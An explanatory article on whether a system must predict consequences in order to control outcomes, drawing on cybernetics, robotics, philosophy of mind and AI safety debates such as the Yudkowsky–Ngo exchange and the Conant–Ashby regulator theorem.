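# Whether controlling outcomes requires modelling their consequences in advance

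## What it means to control an outcome and to model it in advance

According to the claim that control requires foresight, a system can reliably bring about chosen outcomes only if it predicts the consequences of its actions before taking them. The question arises in control engineering, psychology, evolutionary biology, artificial intelligence research, and cybernetics, which studies how systems use information to reach goals and maintain them despite interference. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes the kind of thinking involved. The system forecasts the outcome of each available action, ranks the outcomes by preference, and takes the action with the best forecast. For example, people who don't like airports still go to them because they predict that doing so will get them to Oxford.

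A chess player who calculates fits the claim well. Before moving, she considers a move, works out the likely replies and her answers to them, and compares the positions at the end of each line. Chess programs do much the same on a larger scale. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) describes them as considering a great many moves and evaluating each one separately.

A thermostat seems to control an outcome without modelling it in advance. It compares a room's temperature with the one set on its dial and turns the heater on if the room is colder. It doesn't record how quickly the room warms or compute what would happen if the heater stayed off. Yet the room stays close to the chosen temperature through cold nights and opened doors. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, places both cases on one scale, with the thermostat pursuing a temperature and the chess engine pursuing checkmate many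 moves ahead. This leaves open whether all control needs foresight or whether foresight appears only further up the scale.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to build a capable system and keep it under control. If a capable system has to predict consequences as it acts, it will contain a model that its makers might inspect and a way to find routes to its goal that they never thought of. If stored responses are enough, the system need not have either, and its makers have to worry more about what those responses do when the surroundings change.

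### One heated room

Suppose a room in winter has a heater, a window, and a thermostat that someone has set to 70°F. Controlling the temperature means bringing it to 70°F and keeping it there, from a range of starting temperatures and despite a range of interference. A single warm afternoon does not count as control, and neither does a lucky fit, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

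Insulation also falls short of control, though less obviously. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) use the same heated room in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* and call what insulation does buffering. Thick walls passively reduce the effect of changes in the weather, but they cannot by themselves keep a room warmer than the average outdoor temperature. Control requires active intervention to maintain a state that the room would otherwise leave. The state need not be steady, since a heat-seeking missile closing in on a moving aircraft controls an outcome in the same sense by continually reducing its distance from the target.

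A disturbance is any influence on the outcome that the controlling system does not choose. In a room with a thermostat, disturbances include the weather, a draught under the door, and someone opening the window or lighting the oven. Nobody could list them all, but the thermostat copes with many of them because they all affect the same thermometer reading.

The policy is the rule that gives the system's action for each situation, however the system stores it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training AI systems, introduces the term with a thermostat whose whole policy fits on a line:

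$$\pi(\text{on} \mid s) = 1 \text{ if } s < 70^\circ\text{F, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $s$ is the current temperature and $\pi$ gives the probability of turning the heater on. If the goal can vary, the policy takes it as a second input, $g$. In this case $g$ is the temperature set on the dial, and the heater goes on whenever $s$ is below $g$.

A predictive model is a different sort of thing. It is anything from which one can compute what is likely to follow from a given action in a given state. For the room it might be a small table: starting from 66°F, ten minutes with the heater on give 68°F, and ten minutes with it off give 65°F. Heylighen and Joslyn state the general condition for such a model to be good. Write $F_a$ for the way the world really changes when the system takes action $a$, $P$ for the perception that turns a state of the world $w$ into an internal representation,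 and $M_a$ for the model's prediction rule. The model succeeds when

$$M_a(P(w)) = P(F_a(w)).$$

In the room, this means that applying the table to the thermometer's current reading gives the same number as reading the thermometer in ten minutes.

Such a table covers actions that nobody takes, and it contains no goal, so an owner who wants to save fuel could use the same table as one who wants the room warm by seven and cold by nine. A condition-action rule like the thermostat's has its goal built in, as Heylighen and Joslyn point out, because a different goal would call for a different action under the same condition. Nobody can compute the temperature ten minutes from now from that rule alone.

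When someone opens a window, a thermostat set to 70°F does nothing until the cold air brings its reading below 70°F. It then turns the heater on and keeps it on until the reading recovers. This is feedback control, which means acting on the measured difference between the present state and the wanted one. Its built-in weakness is that an error must appear before anything corrects it. In practice the weakness is often small, because deviations tend to grow slowly and a sensitive thermostat can start heating when the room has lost a tenth of a degree.

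Suppose instead that the heater is controlled by a weather forecast. If frost is forecast for six, the heater starts at five and the room never cools. This is feedforward control, which means acting on a prediction of a disturbance's effect before the effect appears. (Heylighen and Joslyn's example uses a temperature sensor outside the room, which works in much the same way.) Something has to relate the outdoor cold to the indoor temperature and get the size and timing of the effect about right.

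A heater driven by a forecast will sometimes make errors. It keeps heating a room that is already warm if someone has lit the oven, and it doesn't compensate for an open window, because the forecast covers neither. Without a thermometer in the room these errors add up, which is why Heylighen and Joslyn hold that feedforward could be free of error in principle but never in practice. They argue that it is still needed when a disturbance comes too suddenly to be corrected afterwards. For example, a person who sees a gun pointing at her needs to move before the bullet arrives.

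Feedback can involve prediction, and feedforward can work without any prediction at the time of acting. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early cybernetics paper, divides feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, with no sign of anticipating where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and corrects its course from what it sees. As an example of feedforward, an installer might work out that 20°F outdoors calls for a heater to run at half power, and wire that into its controller. The controller then only looks up a response, because the installer did all the predicting years earlier.

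### Three readings of the claim

The installer's case shows that the claim depends heavily on who does the modelling and when. The claim can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for or against one reading may not affect the others.

On the look-ahead reading, the system predicts the results of alternatives and compares them when it acts. A chess program that searches does this. It has an explicit model, meaning a separate part that the system consults, and a procedure for consulting it. Having a model is not enough, because a system can use one to predict without planning. Demski describes a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and then steers by a fixed formula, without searching among alternatives, though Demski is unsure whether actual missiles work this way.

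A thermostat controls an outcome without comparing predicted alternatives, so it refutes the look-ahead reading as a universal claim. A defender will probably answer that the claim was about outcomes harder to control than room temperature. That is a fair answer, but it narrows the claim, and someone then has to specify which outcomes it covers. To refute the narrower version, a critic would need a system that reaches these harder outcomes, in situations nobody prepared it for, without comparing predicted results. A large enough stock of ready responses could produce the same chess moves as calculation, so the critic could not settle the matter by watching the system perform and would have to look inside it or change its surroundings.

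The weaker reading, the information reading, is that a policy which controls an outcome must carry enough information to predict consequences, even if the system never uses it that way. The model may then be implicit, with no separate part that holds it, but an observer can recover predictions from the system's behaviour or its internal states. Even a thermostat's behaviour supports a limited prediction. Suppose an observer knows that a device keeps a room at 70°F, and sees it close a switch when the room is cold and open it when the room is warm. The observer can infer that closing the switch adds heat, but not how much or how fast, because the same rule works in a draughty attic and in a well-insulated cellar. The inference also depends on knowing the goal, since the observer would infer the opposite about the switch if the device behaved the same way in order to make the room as cold as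 possible.

The example of the attic and the cellar suggests a way to refute the information reading, which is to find two environments where the same actions have different consequences but one policy controls the outcome equally well. Because the policy is the same in both, it cannot contain the information that tells them apart. Whether this refutes the reading depends on how much information counts as "enough". A defender can reply that the thermostat has a very simple task and so needs only a very simple model. Until someone supplies a measure that ties the amount of information to the range of goals and disturbances, defenders can reconcile the reading with almost any counterexample, so it has little value.

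On the earlier-work reading, the system need not look ahead, because a designer, a course of training or natural selection did the predicting or testing beforehand. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the heater is changed so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat does not adapt, and it keeps switching the device on as the room gets colder. Its designers would likely have built it differently if they had known of the change. Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent only if it would change its policy once its actions came to have different effects. By that definition, the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it, not the thermostat alone.

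Their test, which is useful whether or not one accepts the definition, is to change what an action does, make the change known, and see what adapts. A chess program that receives a new rule for how knights move can use the rule in its next calculation. A thermostat has no input for information about changes to the heater, so its maker or further training would have to adapt it. The change must be made known because a planner with an outdated model will also go wrong.

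Because it allows for "predicting or testing", the earlier-work reading has a strict form and a loose one. The strict form requires that somebody or something actually predicted. *Optimisation*, an online essay that contrasts behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour selected for its results, allows for this in a footnote, which says that the entity may make the predictions itself or a predicting entity may have crafted it. In the loose form, earlier trials are enough. The textbook's thermostat, for instance, begins by flipping the heater on and off at random and arrives at its rule over many episodes of trial and error, without using an engineer's knowledge of heaters. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, another online essay, distinguishes the two by how the selection is made. Outer processes of this kind select by the actual consequences of particular runs, while a planner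 would compare the expected consequences of several imagined ones. Some cases combine the two. Engineers may train a robot's controller inside a physics simulation, as Demski notes, and the controller then learns by trial, but the trials take place inside a predictive model.

A single controller produced by trials alone, with no prediction anywhere in its history, would refute the strict form. The loose form is much harder to refute, because a counterexample would have to control an outcome reliably without having been designed, trained or selected, and that would be a remarkable accident. The loose form is therefore probably true, but it is a weak claim, because "modelled in advance" now means only "sorted in advance from versions that did not work".

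Riegler (2003), in *Whose anticipations?*, asks who or what constructs a system's expectations of the future. Riegler credits the standard definition of an anticipatory system to Rosen, but disputes its assumption that the system actively builds the predictive model from which it anticipates. Riegler argues that implicit anticipation underlies every other form. If Riegler is right, even the chess player's calculation depends on anticipation that involves no calculation.

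Trials can work without any foresight. Undirected search means producing variants without regard to their likely results and keeping those that work. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a water animal that registers three conditions (too hot, too cold, just right) and has three possible actions (swim up to warmer water, swim down to colder water, do nothing). That makes $3^3 = 27$ possible policies. Three of them keep the animal near the right temperature, and the other 24 eventually kill it. Mutation produces policies at random, animals with fatal policies die, and the one of the three viable policies that wastes the least energy eventually becomes dominant. The resulting animal regulates its temperature much as a thermostat would, though no step in the process involved a prediction. Evolution is the standard counterexample because it has produced far more intricate controllers than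 this one, even though natural selection, as Arbital observes, has no mind and no explicit model of the world. It bears most directly on the strict form of the earlier-work reading. It counts against the look-ahead reading only through organisms that do not themselves plan, and it does not count against the information reading, because a policy shaped by selection may still carry a good deal of information about the surroundings that shaped it.

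## Philosophical arguments for and against the need for foresight

The case for foresight starts from the fact that most of the actions available to a system would not achieve its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher behind Arbital's account of consequentialist cognition, built an argument on this and defended it in September 2021 in a long written exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who questioned its details. In Yudkowsky's view, a wide range of problems have the same form. One function gives the result of an action, another scores that result, and the problem is to find an action that scores highly. Because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A person can get food in very different environments, and Yudkowsky concludes that something inside the person must in effect be searching for movements that lead to food.

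One way to search is backward chaining. The system starts from the desired outcome, works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. A 2007 post by Yudkowsky gives an example from a 1970 experiment by Döhl. Food is locked in a transparent box, the key to that box is locked in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of boxes leads to nothing. The animal must choose between two keys, only one of which starts the series that ends in food. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, and Yudkowsky knew of no non-primate that could.

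### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky never set his argument out as a list, and he claims less than its last line. A reconstruction might run as follows.

1. Some outcomes are rare: very few of the possible sequences of actions lead to them.
2. In a new situation, a system has no stored sequence that already works.
3. A system that reaches rare outcomes in one new situation after another is not doing so by luck.
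4. So whatever selects its actions is sensitive to their consequences. If those actions had led elsewhere, it would have selected others.
5. Before it acts, a system can be sensitive to consequences only by predicting them.
6. So the system predicts the consequences of its actions before it takes them.

A simple example illustrates the rarity in premise 1. A plan with twenty steps and ten options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions. If a billion of them work, a random choice succeeds about once in a hundred billion tries.

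But a thermostat also reaches a rare outcome in this sense. Suppose it sets the heater on or off once a minute through a ten-hour night. There are $2^{600}$ possible sequences of settings, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$, and only a tiny fraction of them keep the room close to 70°F. The thermostat produces one of those few sequences every winter night because it makes one setting at a time and gets a new temperature reading before the next. Similarly, a lock with twenty ten-position dials takes at most 200 trials to open if each dial clicks when it is right. Rarity creates a need for foresight only if partial progress gives no usable signal, a condition missing from premise 1.

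Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as new. The thermostat's old rule still works in weather that has never occurred before, because turning on the heater still warms the room. The argument needs situations that are new in a stronger sense, where old responses fail or the system has no response at all. Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind. Natural selection never optimised humans for space flight, yet humans fly into space. Beavers build dams, but no animal digs up iron ore, burns wood into charcoal and makes itself iron claws, although the claws would presumably be useful. A half-finished furnace is worth nothing to an animal, so partial progress towards the claws brings no reward.

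Ngo objected to such examples that humans rely heavily on culture, and people who grow up without it are bad at reaching goals. Yudkowsky replied that human genes assume certain constants in the environment, and that people who lack them end up as broken machines. That may well be right, but it doesn't tell us how much people who do have them rely on looking ahead to reach their goals. A smith can follow an inherited recipe without knowing why each step matters. The iron example is therefore evidence of foresight or accumulated trials somewhere in the history of smelting, but not necessarily in the smith.

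Nate Soares, who moderated the exchange, supported the steps from reliability to sensitivity. He imagined a plan that makes whoever carries it out wealthy in a wide variety of situations, whatever obstacles come up. He argued that such a plan must contain mechanisms for correcting course. This seems right, but a thermostat also corrects course, and it does so without foresight. A plan written in advance does need some kind of anticipation, because it has to provide for obstacles that have not yet appeared. Soares allowed that a system that replans along the way has an easier job, since it can deal with each obstacle as it begins to appear.

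Sensitivity to consequences is therefore a fairly safe conclusion, and premise 5 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Yudkowsky himself gave a counterexample when Ngo asked him where in a cat the search happens. He replied that it is scattered. Failing to catch a mouse may adjust little bits all over a cat's brain, and the next time the cat hunts, it simply looks up the adjusted patterns. These patterns all point towards catching the mouse because past results shaped them, although looking them up involves no obvious search.

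Arbital calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it repeats what worked before without modelling the consequences. A program that learns to play the video game Pong may have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle, and may only repeat what won before. A rat that has learned a maze repeats turns that once led to food. In each case, past outcomes shaped the policy, which works for as long as the game or the maze stays the same. Natural selection also depends on past outcomes, so it did not immediately adjust when humans started to use birth control.

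So premise 5 is false as it stands, because a policy can be sensitive to the consequences of earlier actions without predicting those of the next one. A defender can answer that earlier consequences help only if the new situation resembles the old ones, and that premise 2 rules out such resemblance. But almost every situation resembles earlier ones in some respects, and the argument sets no limit on how much resemblance is allowed.

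Yudkowsky was predicting which systems training is likely to find first, so he could be right even if control without foresight is possible. When Ngo paraphrased him as saying what an AI "will need" to do, he objected that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". In principle, he said, one could build a system that can drive only red cars, but a system trained on red cars will almost certainly drive blue ones too. He expected systems trained to do difficult things to acquire general search in much the same way.

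### The outcome pump

The outcome pump, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is the most extreme case of sensitivity to outcomes without prediction. The device contains a tiny time machine and no mind. Its user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and then flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, because tails would have led to a reset.

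The device can also favour some outcomes over others by degrees. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of outcome $x$ without the device, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the device resets time if $x$ occurs. The probability that the user ends up seeing $x$ is then

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)\,(1-q(x))}{\sum_y P(y)\,(1-q(y))}.$$

If the device resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100. The formula for this result includes $P(x)$, the probability of outcome $x$ without resets, but the device never computes it. The device lets each event happen and then either keeps or discards the outcome.

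In the story, a man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. He sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets the specification by moving her far from the centre. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much information it takes to specify what a person values. In a note added in 2024, he insisted that the story was not about what an AI could predict or understand.

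The pump is a counterexample to premise 5. It brings about chosen, improbable outcomes in situations nobody prepared it for, using only a sensor for the result and a way to undo failures. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky used it to argue that consequentialism is a property of the work and not of the system that does it. On this view, a plan that leads to a particular result through a complicated world is equally consequentialist whether a mind or a time machine produced it. That may be a good way to think about the dangers of such plans, but a device with no model can be consequentialist in this sense, so we can't infer from a system's consequentialist results that it contains a predictive model.

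Nobody has an outcome pump, so a defender of foresight can still argue that a system which cannot undo its failures must predict them. But there are two other substitutes for a reset. A population can lose the individuals that fail and keep the rest, and an individual can survive its mistakes and not repeat them. Both share an advantage of the pump that *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* points out. Chaos limits how far ahead any system can usefully predict, however much computing power it has, but it doesn't hinder a process that waits to see what happens.

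### Dennett's ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), classifies creatures by which of these substitutes they use. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, and selection tests the whole animal. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different responses during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test possible actions against an inner environment before trying any outside. Popper said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

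When members of a Darwinian species reach a cliff edge in the dark, those that walk on die, and later generations inherit whatever made the survivors stop. A Skinnerian animal learns well from a thorn but can't learn from the cliff, because the first fall kills it. A Popperian animal can reject the step without taking it, provided that its inner environment contains enough correct information about cliffs. Dennett stresses that without this information, the inner test would be no better than chance.

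This is a good argument that foresight is valuable, particularly when mistakes are fatal or results arrive too late to learn from. It doesn't show that control requires foresight, since animals on the lower rungs also feed themselves and avoid most dangers. Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives an example of late results. A squirrel that eats a nut today will have more offspring months later, because it stores fat, survives the winter and mates. The squirrel can't predict that chain, and the offspring come too late for it to learn by trial. Instead, selection has tied an immediate reward, the pleasure of eating nuts, to an outcome the squirrel never considers.

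In Dennett's account, the inner environment gets its information from selection and learning, so prediction at the top of the ladder depends on trial and error lower down. If a Popperian animal instead had to check each item of that information by foresight, it would need a further inner environment to do the checking. The ladder therefore fits better with the loose form of the earlier-work reading than with the idea that all control begins with a prediction.

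### Robots without maps

Those who deny that control requires foresight argue that explanations of intelligent behaviour in general, including much of what looks like planning, should not start with prediction from an internal model.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that robots act better when they use the world as its own model. At the time, many robots turned their sensor readings into a description of their surroundings, planned a route through the description, and then moved. Brooks built his robots from layers that each connect sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer steers away from nearby objects. A layer above it picks a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third looks for distant places and tries to reach them. The robot has no map to update when someone steps into its path. The lowest layer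 moves it aside, and the layer above corrects for the detour.

Another of these robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from offices. Its arm moved until the two fingers were on either side of a can. The hand had a separate reflex that closed it whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The arm sent no instruction to grasp, because positioning the fingers around the can triggered the reflex. A watcher could easily have described Herbert as a robot that wanted a can and worked out how to get it.

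### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar point with an eighteenth-century machine in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). The problem is to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the load and steam pressure vary. An engineer who thinks in terms of computation might divide this into steps: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed, calculate the valve setting that would produce it, and move the valve.

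James Watt's governor does none of this. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so that the valve closes as they rise. Less steam then reaches the engine and it slows down. If the engine becomes too slow, the balls drop, the valve opens and the speed recovers. Van Gelder gives the motion of the arms as

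$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

$\theta$ is the angle of the arms, $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ is the gearing between the engine and the spindle, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms, and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The first term represents the outward push on the arms, the second the downward pull of gravity, and the third the damping from friction. At every moment, the engine's speed is changing the angle of the arms and the angle is changing the speed through the valve. The governor has no separate stage for taking a measurement or working out a response.

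Van Gelder also claimed that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed, on the grounds that the angle stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. Even if Bechtel is right, the governor controls the speed without a predictive model, because the angle represents only the present speed, not what the speed would be if the valve closed halfway.

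### Perceptual control theory

William Powers tried to explain human behaviour using the same kind of control that regulates a steam engine. His *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) argues that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. According to *Book Review* (2017), an online review of the book, the theory treats control systems like thermostats as the basic units of the human brain. Powers arranges these units in levels, and a higher unit sets the reference values for the units below it instead of commanding muscles directly. For example, wanting to stay in a lane sets a target position for the steering wheel, which sets a target tension in the arms.

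Powers had a simple demonstration with two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter holds one end, a volunteer holds the other, and the volunteer tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table. Let $d$ be the position of the experimenter's hand, $o$ the position of the volunteer's, and $r$ the position of the dot. With identical bands, the knot is at $p = (o+d)/2$. Suppose the volunteer follows the simplest possible rule and moves in proportion to the visible error:

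$$\frac{do}{dt} = k(r - p), \quad k > 0.$$

The hand comes to rest only when $p = r$, which means that $o = 2r - d$. If the experimenter pulls ten centimetres to the left, the volunteer's hand ends up ten centimetres further to the right. The rule uses only the distance between the knot and the dot, so it would work just as well if the volunteer could not see the experimenter's hand. The volunteer does not have to predict the effect of each pull or work out the exact response, although an observer might think they had.

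Richard Kennaway, who based a simulated walking robot on Powers's theory, argued more generally in online posts that control is possible "without models". He accepts that a controller can use models and predictions, and denies only that the task requires them. He also accepts that a thermostat's designer has a model, since the designer must know that the heater warms the room. In the rubber-band rule, the corresponding knowledge is the sign of $k$. If $k$ is negative, the hand moves the wrong way and the error grows.

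Some of Kennaway's readers objected that a thermometer's reading corresponds to the room's temperature and so is already a model of it. Kennaway thought this made the word "model" trivial. He is right under the definition used here, because nobody can compute an action's effect from a temperature reading alone. His concession about the designer matters more. It is compatible with the earlier-work reading, though the sign of $k$ is so little information that a couple of trials could reveal it.

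### How much of behaviour is like this

Defenders of foresight reply that all these systems perform easy tasks. Each keeps some quantity near a target, detects any error quickly, and can correct itself thousands of times. The philosophy paper *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* gives a negative feedback loop as the general condition for a variable to stay stable, meaning that the variable influences its own rate of change through the loop. Body temperature and a car's speed under cruise control both meet this condition. Winning a lawsuit or being the first to cross a desert does not obviously involve such a variable.

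David Kirsh made the objection specific in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks. He thought Brooks's approach would work poorly for activities that depend on what other agents will do, precautions against dangers that the senses can't yet detect, and following advice or a new recipe. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994), in *Doing without Representing?*, call such problems "representation-hungry". Packing a raincoat on a sunny morning is an example, because the rain hasn't come yet. The governor's task is different, because the speed it has to control is always acting on its arms.

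Döhl's boxes show why feedback fails in such a case. Neither key is nearer to the food in any way an animal could use as an error signal. A wrong choice produces no visible error until much later, when the animal has already lost its chance. The animal might memorise which key is right, but that fails if someone rearranges the boxes. Tracing the connections from the food back to the key still works, and it means predicting what each key would open.

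The counter-reply is that very little of life resembles Döhl's boxes. *Book Review* gives a first-person account of driving on a motorway, noticing that every action seemed to fit perceptual control theory, and taking the theory more seriously as a result. Introspection is weak evidence, but this is at least an example from ordinary human skill. Ngo asked whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the pitch counts as searching. He also described writing a poem line by line, looking only a few words ahead, and ending up with a long, highly polished piece. Short steps with frequent correction can achieve a lot, and an observer who sees only the result will tend to overestimate how much of it the writer planned.

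Both sides can be right, because a person can use foresight rarely and still depend on it for important outcomes. Someone who travels to Oxford spends hours walking, steering and keeping her balance by feedback, and perhaps a minute working out that she needs to go to the airport. Feedback guides nearly all of her movements, but she ends up in Oxford because of that minute of planning, unless she makes the trip every week and goes to the airport out of habit. The examples of skilled behaviour therefore refute the claim that *all* control needs foresight, but not the claim that a few decisions need it and that a great deal depends on them.

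### Foresight for some tasks and not others

If only some decisions need foresight, asking whether a whole agent is consequentialist may be a mistake. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* distinguishes task-specific optimisation from total optimisation. A task-specific optimiser searches and plans for certain problems, such as a chess position or a travel itinerary, and otherwise relies on learned rules. A total optimiser would choose every action by its expected effect on a fixed final goal. If its goal were to save lives, it would eat, sleep and play only because it had calculated that doing so would save the most lives.

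The essay argues that total optimisation requires far too much computation for anything that has to act in real time. A child using it would have to estimate how a stubbed toe would affect her future fertility before deciding to avoid one. She actually avoids it because it hurts, and natural selection long ago made such injuries painful. A reader of the essay replied that a powerful system would probably use rules of thumb for most decisions, but would still use explicit reasoning to handle new situations and improve the rules. This reply is compatible with the essay's argument, but it doesn't explain how the system would recognise when its rules no longer apply. If it had to plan in order to decide whether to plan, it would never start.

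Ngo defended a related distinction between doing consequentialist reasoning and being a consequentialist. He imagined a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and outputs a plan, without acting on it. He said this system would only do the reasoning, because it wouldn't use it to pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that the description was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he thought the difference was small, because anyone could give the planner the actual situation as its "hypothetical" and carry out the plan. The two disagreed about how much the distinction improves safety, but they were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests on whether foresight can, at least in principle, be confined to particular tasks.

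They disagreed more about how much a system could do with stored responses. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a book of regulations, which he said would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to be effective, while an agent that models the world can work out what to do from a simple goal. In the same exchange he conceded that a huge number of shallow, overlapping patterns might do more than he expected, and Soares admitted that language models had already surprised him in this way. Thought experiments cannot establish how many rules are enough, because that depends on how much situations repeat and how well one rule covers many of them, which is a question for planning theory. Argument alone also cannot establish whether a sufficiently good set of rules must itself contain a model, as a well-known theorem about regulators seems to imply, or whether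 animals and trained networks in fact look ahead when they succeed.

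## Theorems about regulators and the systems they regulate

A theorem from cybernetics is the best-known attempt to prove that a good enough set of responses must contain a model. It grew out of the work of W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied regulators, which are systems meant to keep some variable steady or within bounds. Ashby had already found that having only a few responses limits what a regulator can do, and one small table can explain both results.

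### Requisite variety

Suppose the heated room now has two identical heaters, each of which adds 10°F, and there are three kinds of night. Without heating, the room settles at 70°F on a mild night, 60°F on a cool night and 50°F on a cold one.

| Night | Both off | Left on | Right on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70°F | 80°F | 80°F | 90°F |
| Cool | 60°F | 70°F | 70°F | 80°F |
| Cold | 50°F | 60°F | 60°F | 70°F |

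A regulator that can detect which of the three kinds of night it is can hold the room at 70°F every time. If the right heater breaks, only two responses remain, and the regulator can at best limit the room to two different temperatures across the three nights.

The reason is that no column of the table contains the same temperature twice. A given response and a given temperature can therefore go together on at most one kind of night, so the number of kinds of night can't exceed the number of responses times the number of temperatures. Ashby called the logarithm of such a number "variety". If $V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V(R)$ that of the responses and $V(E)$ that of the outcomes, then

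$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

The online article *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law in this form, where $K$ stands for buffering, the passive damping that thick walls provide. In the table, $K$ is zero. If the walls were so thick that cool and cold nights had the same effect, a column would contain the same temperature twice, and the regulator could manage with fewer responses.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The description seems fair, because the law follows by counting once we assume that no column repeats a temperature. But we have to know the room to tell whether that assumption holds.

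The law is also consistent with the ordinary thermostat, which has two settings but copes with far more than two kinds of weather. To apply the law here, we need to count sequences of settings, and a thermostat whose setting can change once a minute has $2^{600}$ sequences available over a ten-hour night. The law doesn't require the thermostat to predict which sequence it will use, but the sequence must depend on the weather, so some information about the weather has to reach the thermostat.

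### From low entropy to a map

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that regulating a system requires a model of it. Engineers often built a model of an airport or an economy before trying to regulate it, but they regarded the model as optional.

The proof measures success by entropy, which is the uncertainty of an outcome in bits: zero if the outcome is always the same, and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. If outcome $z$ has probability $p(z)$, the entropy is

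$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Suppose the three kinds of night are equally common. If the heaters are always off, the room is at 70°F, 60°F or 50°F equally often, and the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower entropy.

The first step is to rule out any randomness that affects the outcome. Suppose a regulator gets 70°F on mild and cool nights, but on cold nights tosses a coin to decide whether to use both heaters or only the left one. The room is at 70°F five times in six and at 60°F once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Weighting the coin towards using both heaters lowers the entropy, because it makes the more common outcome even more common. The entropy reaches zero when the regulator always uses both heaters on cold nights.

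The same change works in any table. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system, we can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. (If they are equally common, a shift in either direction works.) So an optimal regulator gets only one outcome from each state, even if it uses several responses to get it.

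The second step removes the randomness that makes no difference. On a cool night, an optimal regulator might toss a coin to choose between the left heater and the right one, since both give 70°F. We can replace the coin with a fixed choice without changing the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves a map $h$ from states to responses: both heaters off on a mild night, the left one on for a cool night, and both on for a cold night. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and call those that keep the coin tosses "unnecessarily complex".

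The last step relies on a definition. Since $h$ maps each state of the system to a response, the regulator's behaviour is the image of the system's behaviour under $h$. Conant and Ashby call anything related to a system by such a map a model of it. They conclude that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

Conant and Ashby don't conclude that the brain looks ahead. They allow that someone may have built the model explicitly or that it may have developed as the regulator improved. The theorem specifies which response goes with each state, but not how the regulator arrives at it. Even a completely successful proof would therefore support only the information reading, that a regulator's responses must reflect the state of the system.

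Conant and Ashby regard feedback as a primitive and inferior kind of regulation because it can only respond to an error. For example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has sensed the cause. They think evolution has moved higher organisms towards this second kind of regulation, but they say the theorem also applies to feedback, though with a weaker sense of "model".

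### What the map leaves out

The map $h$ has three entries, none of which is a temperature. Someone who also knows that the regulator always achieves 70°F can use the map to fill in only three of the table's twelve cells. If the owner decides that 60°F is enough on a cold night, the table shows that one heater will do, but the map doesn't. A predictive model, as defined for the heated room, is something like the table, and the theorem gives only the map.

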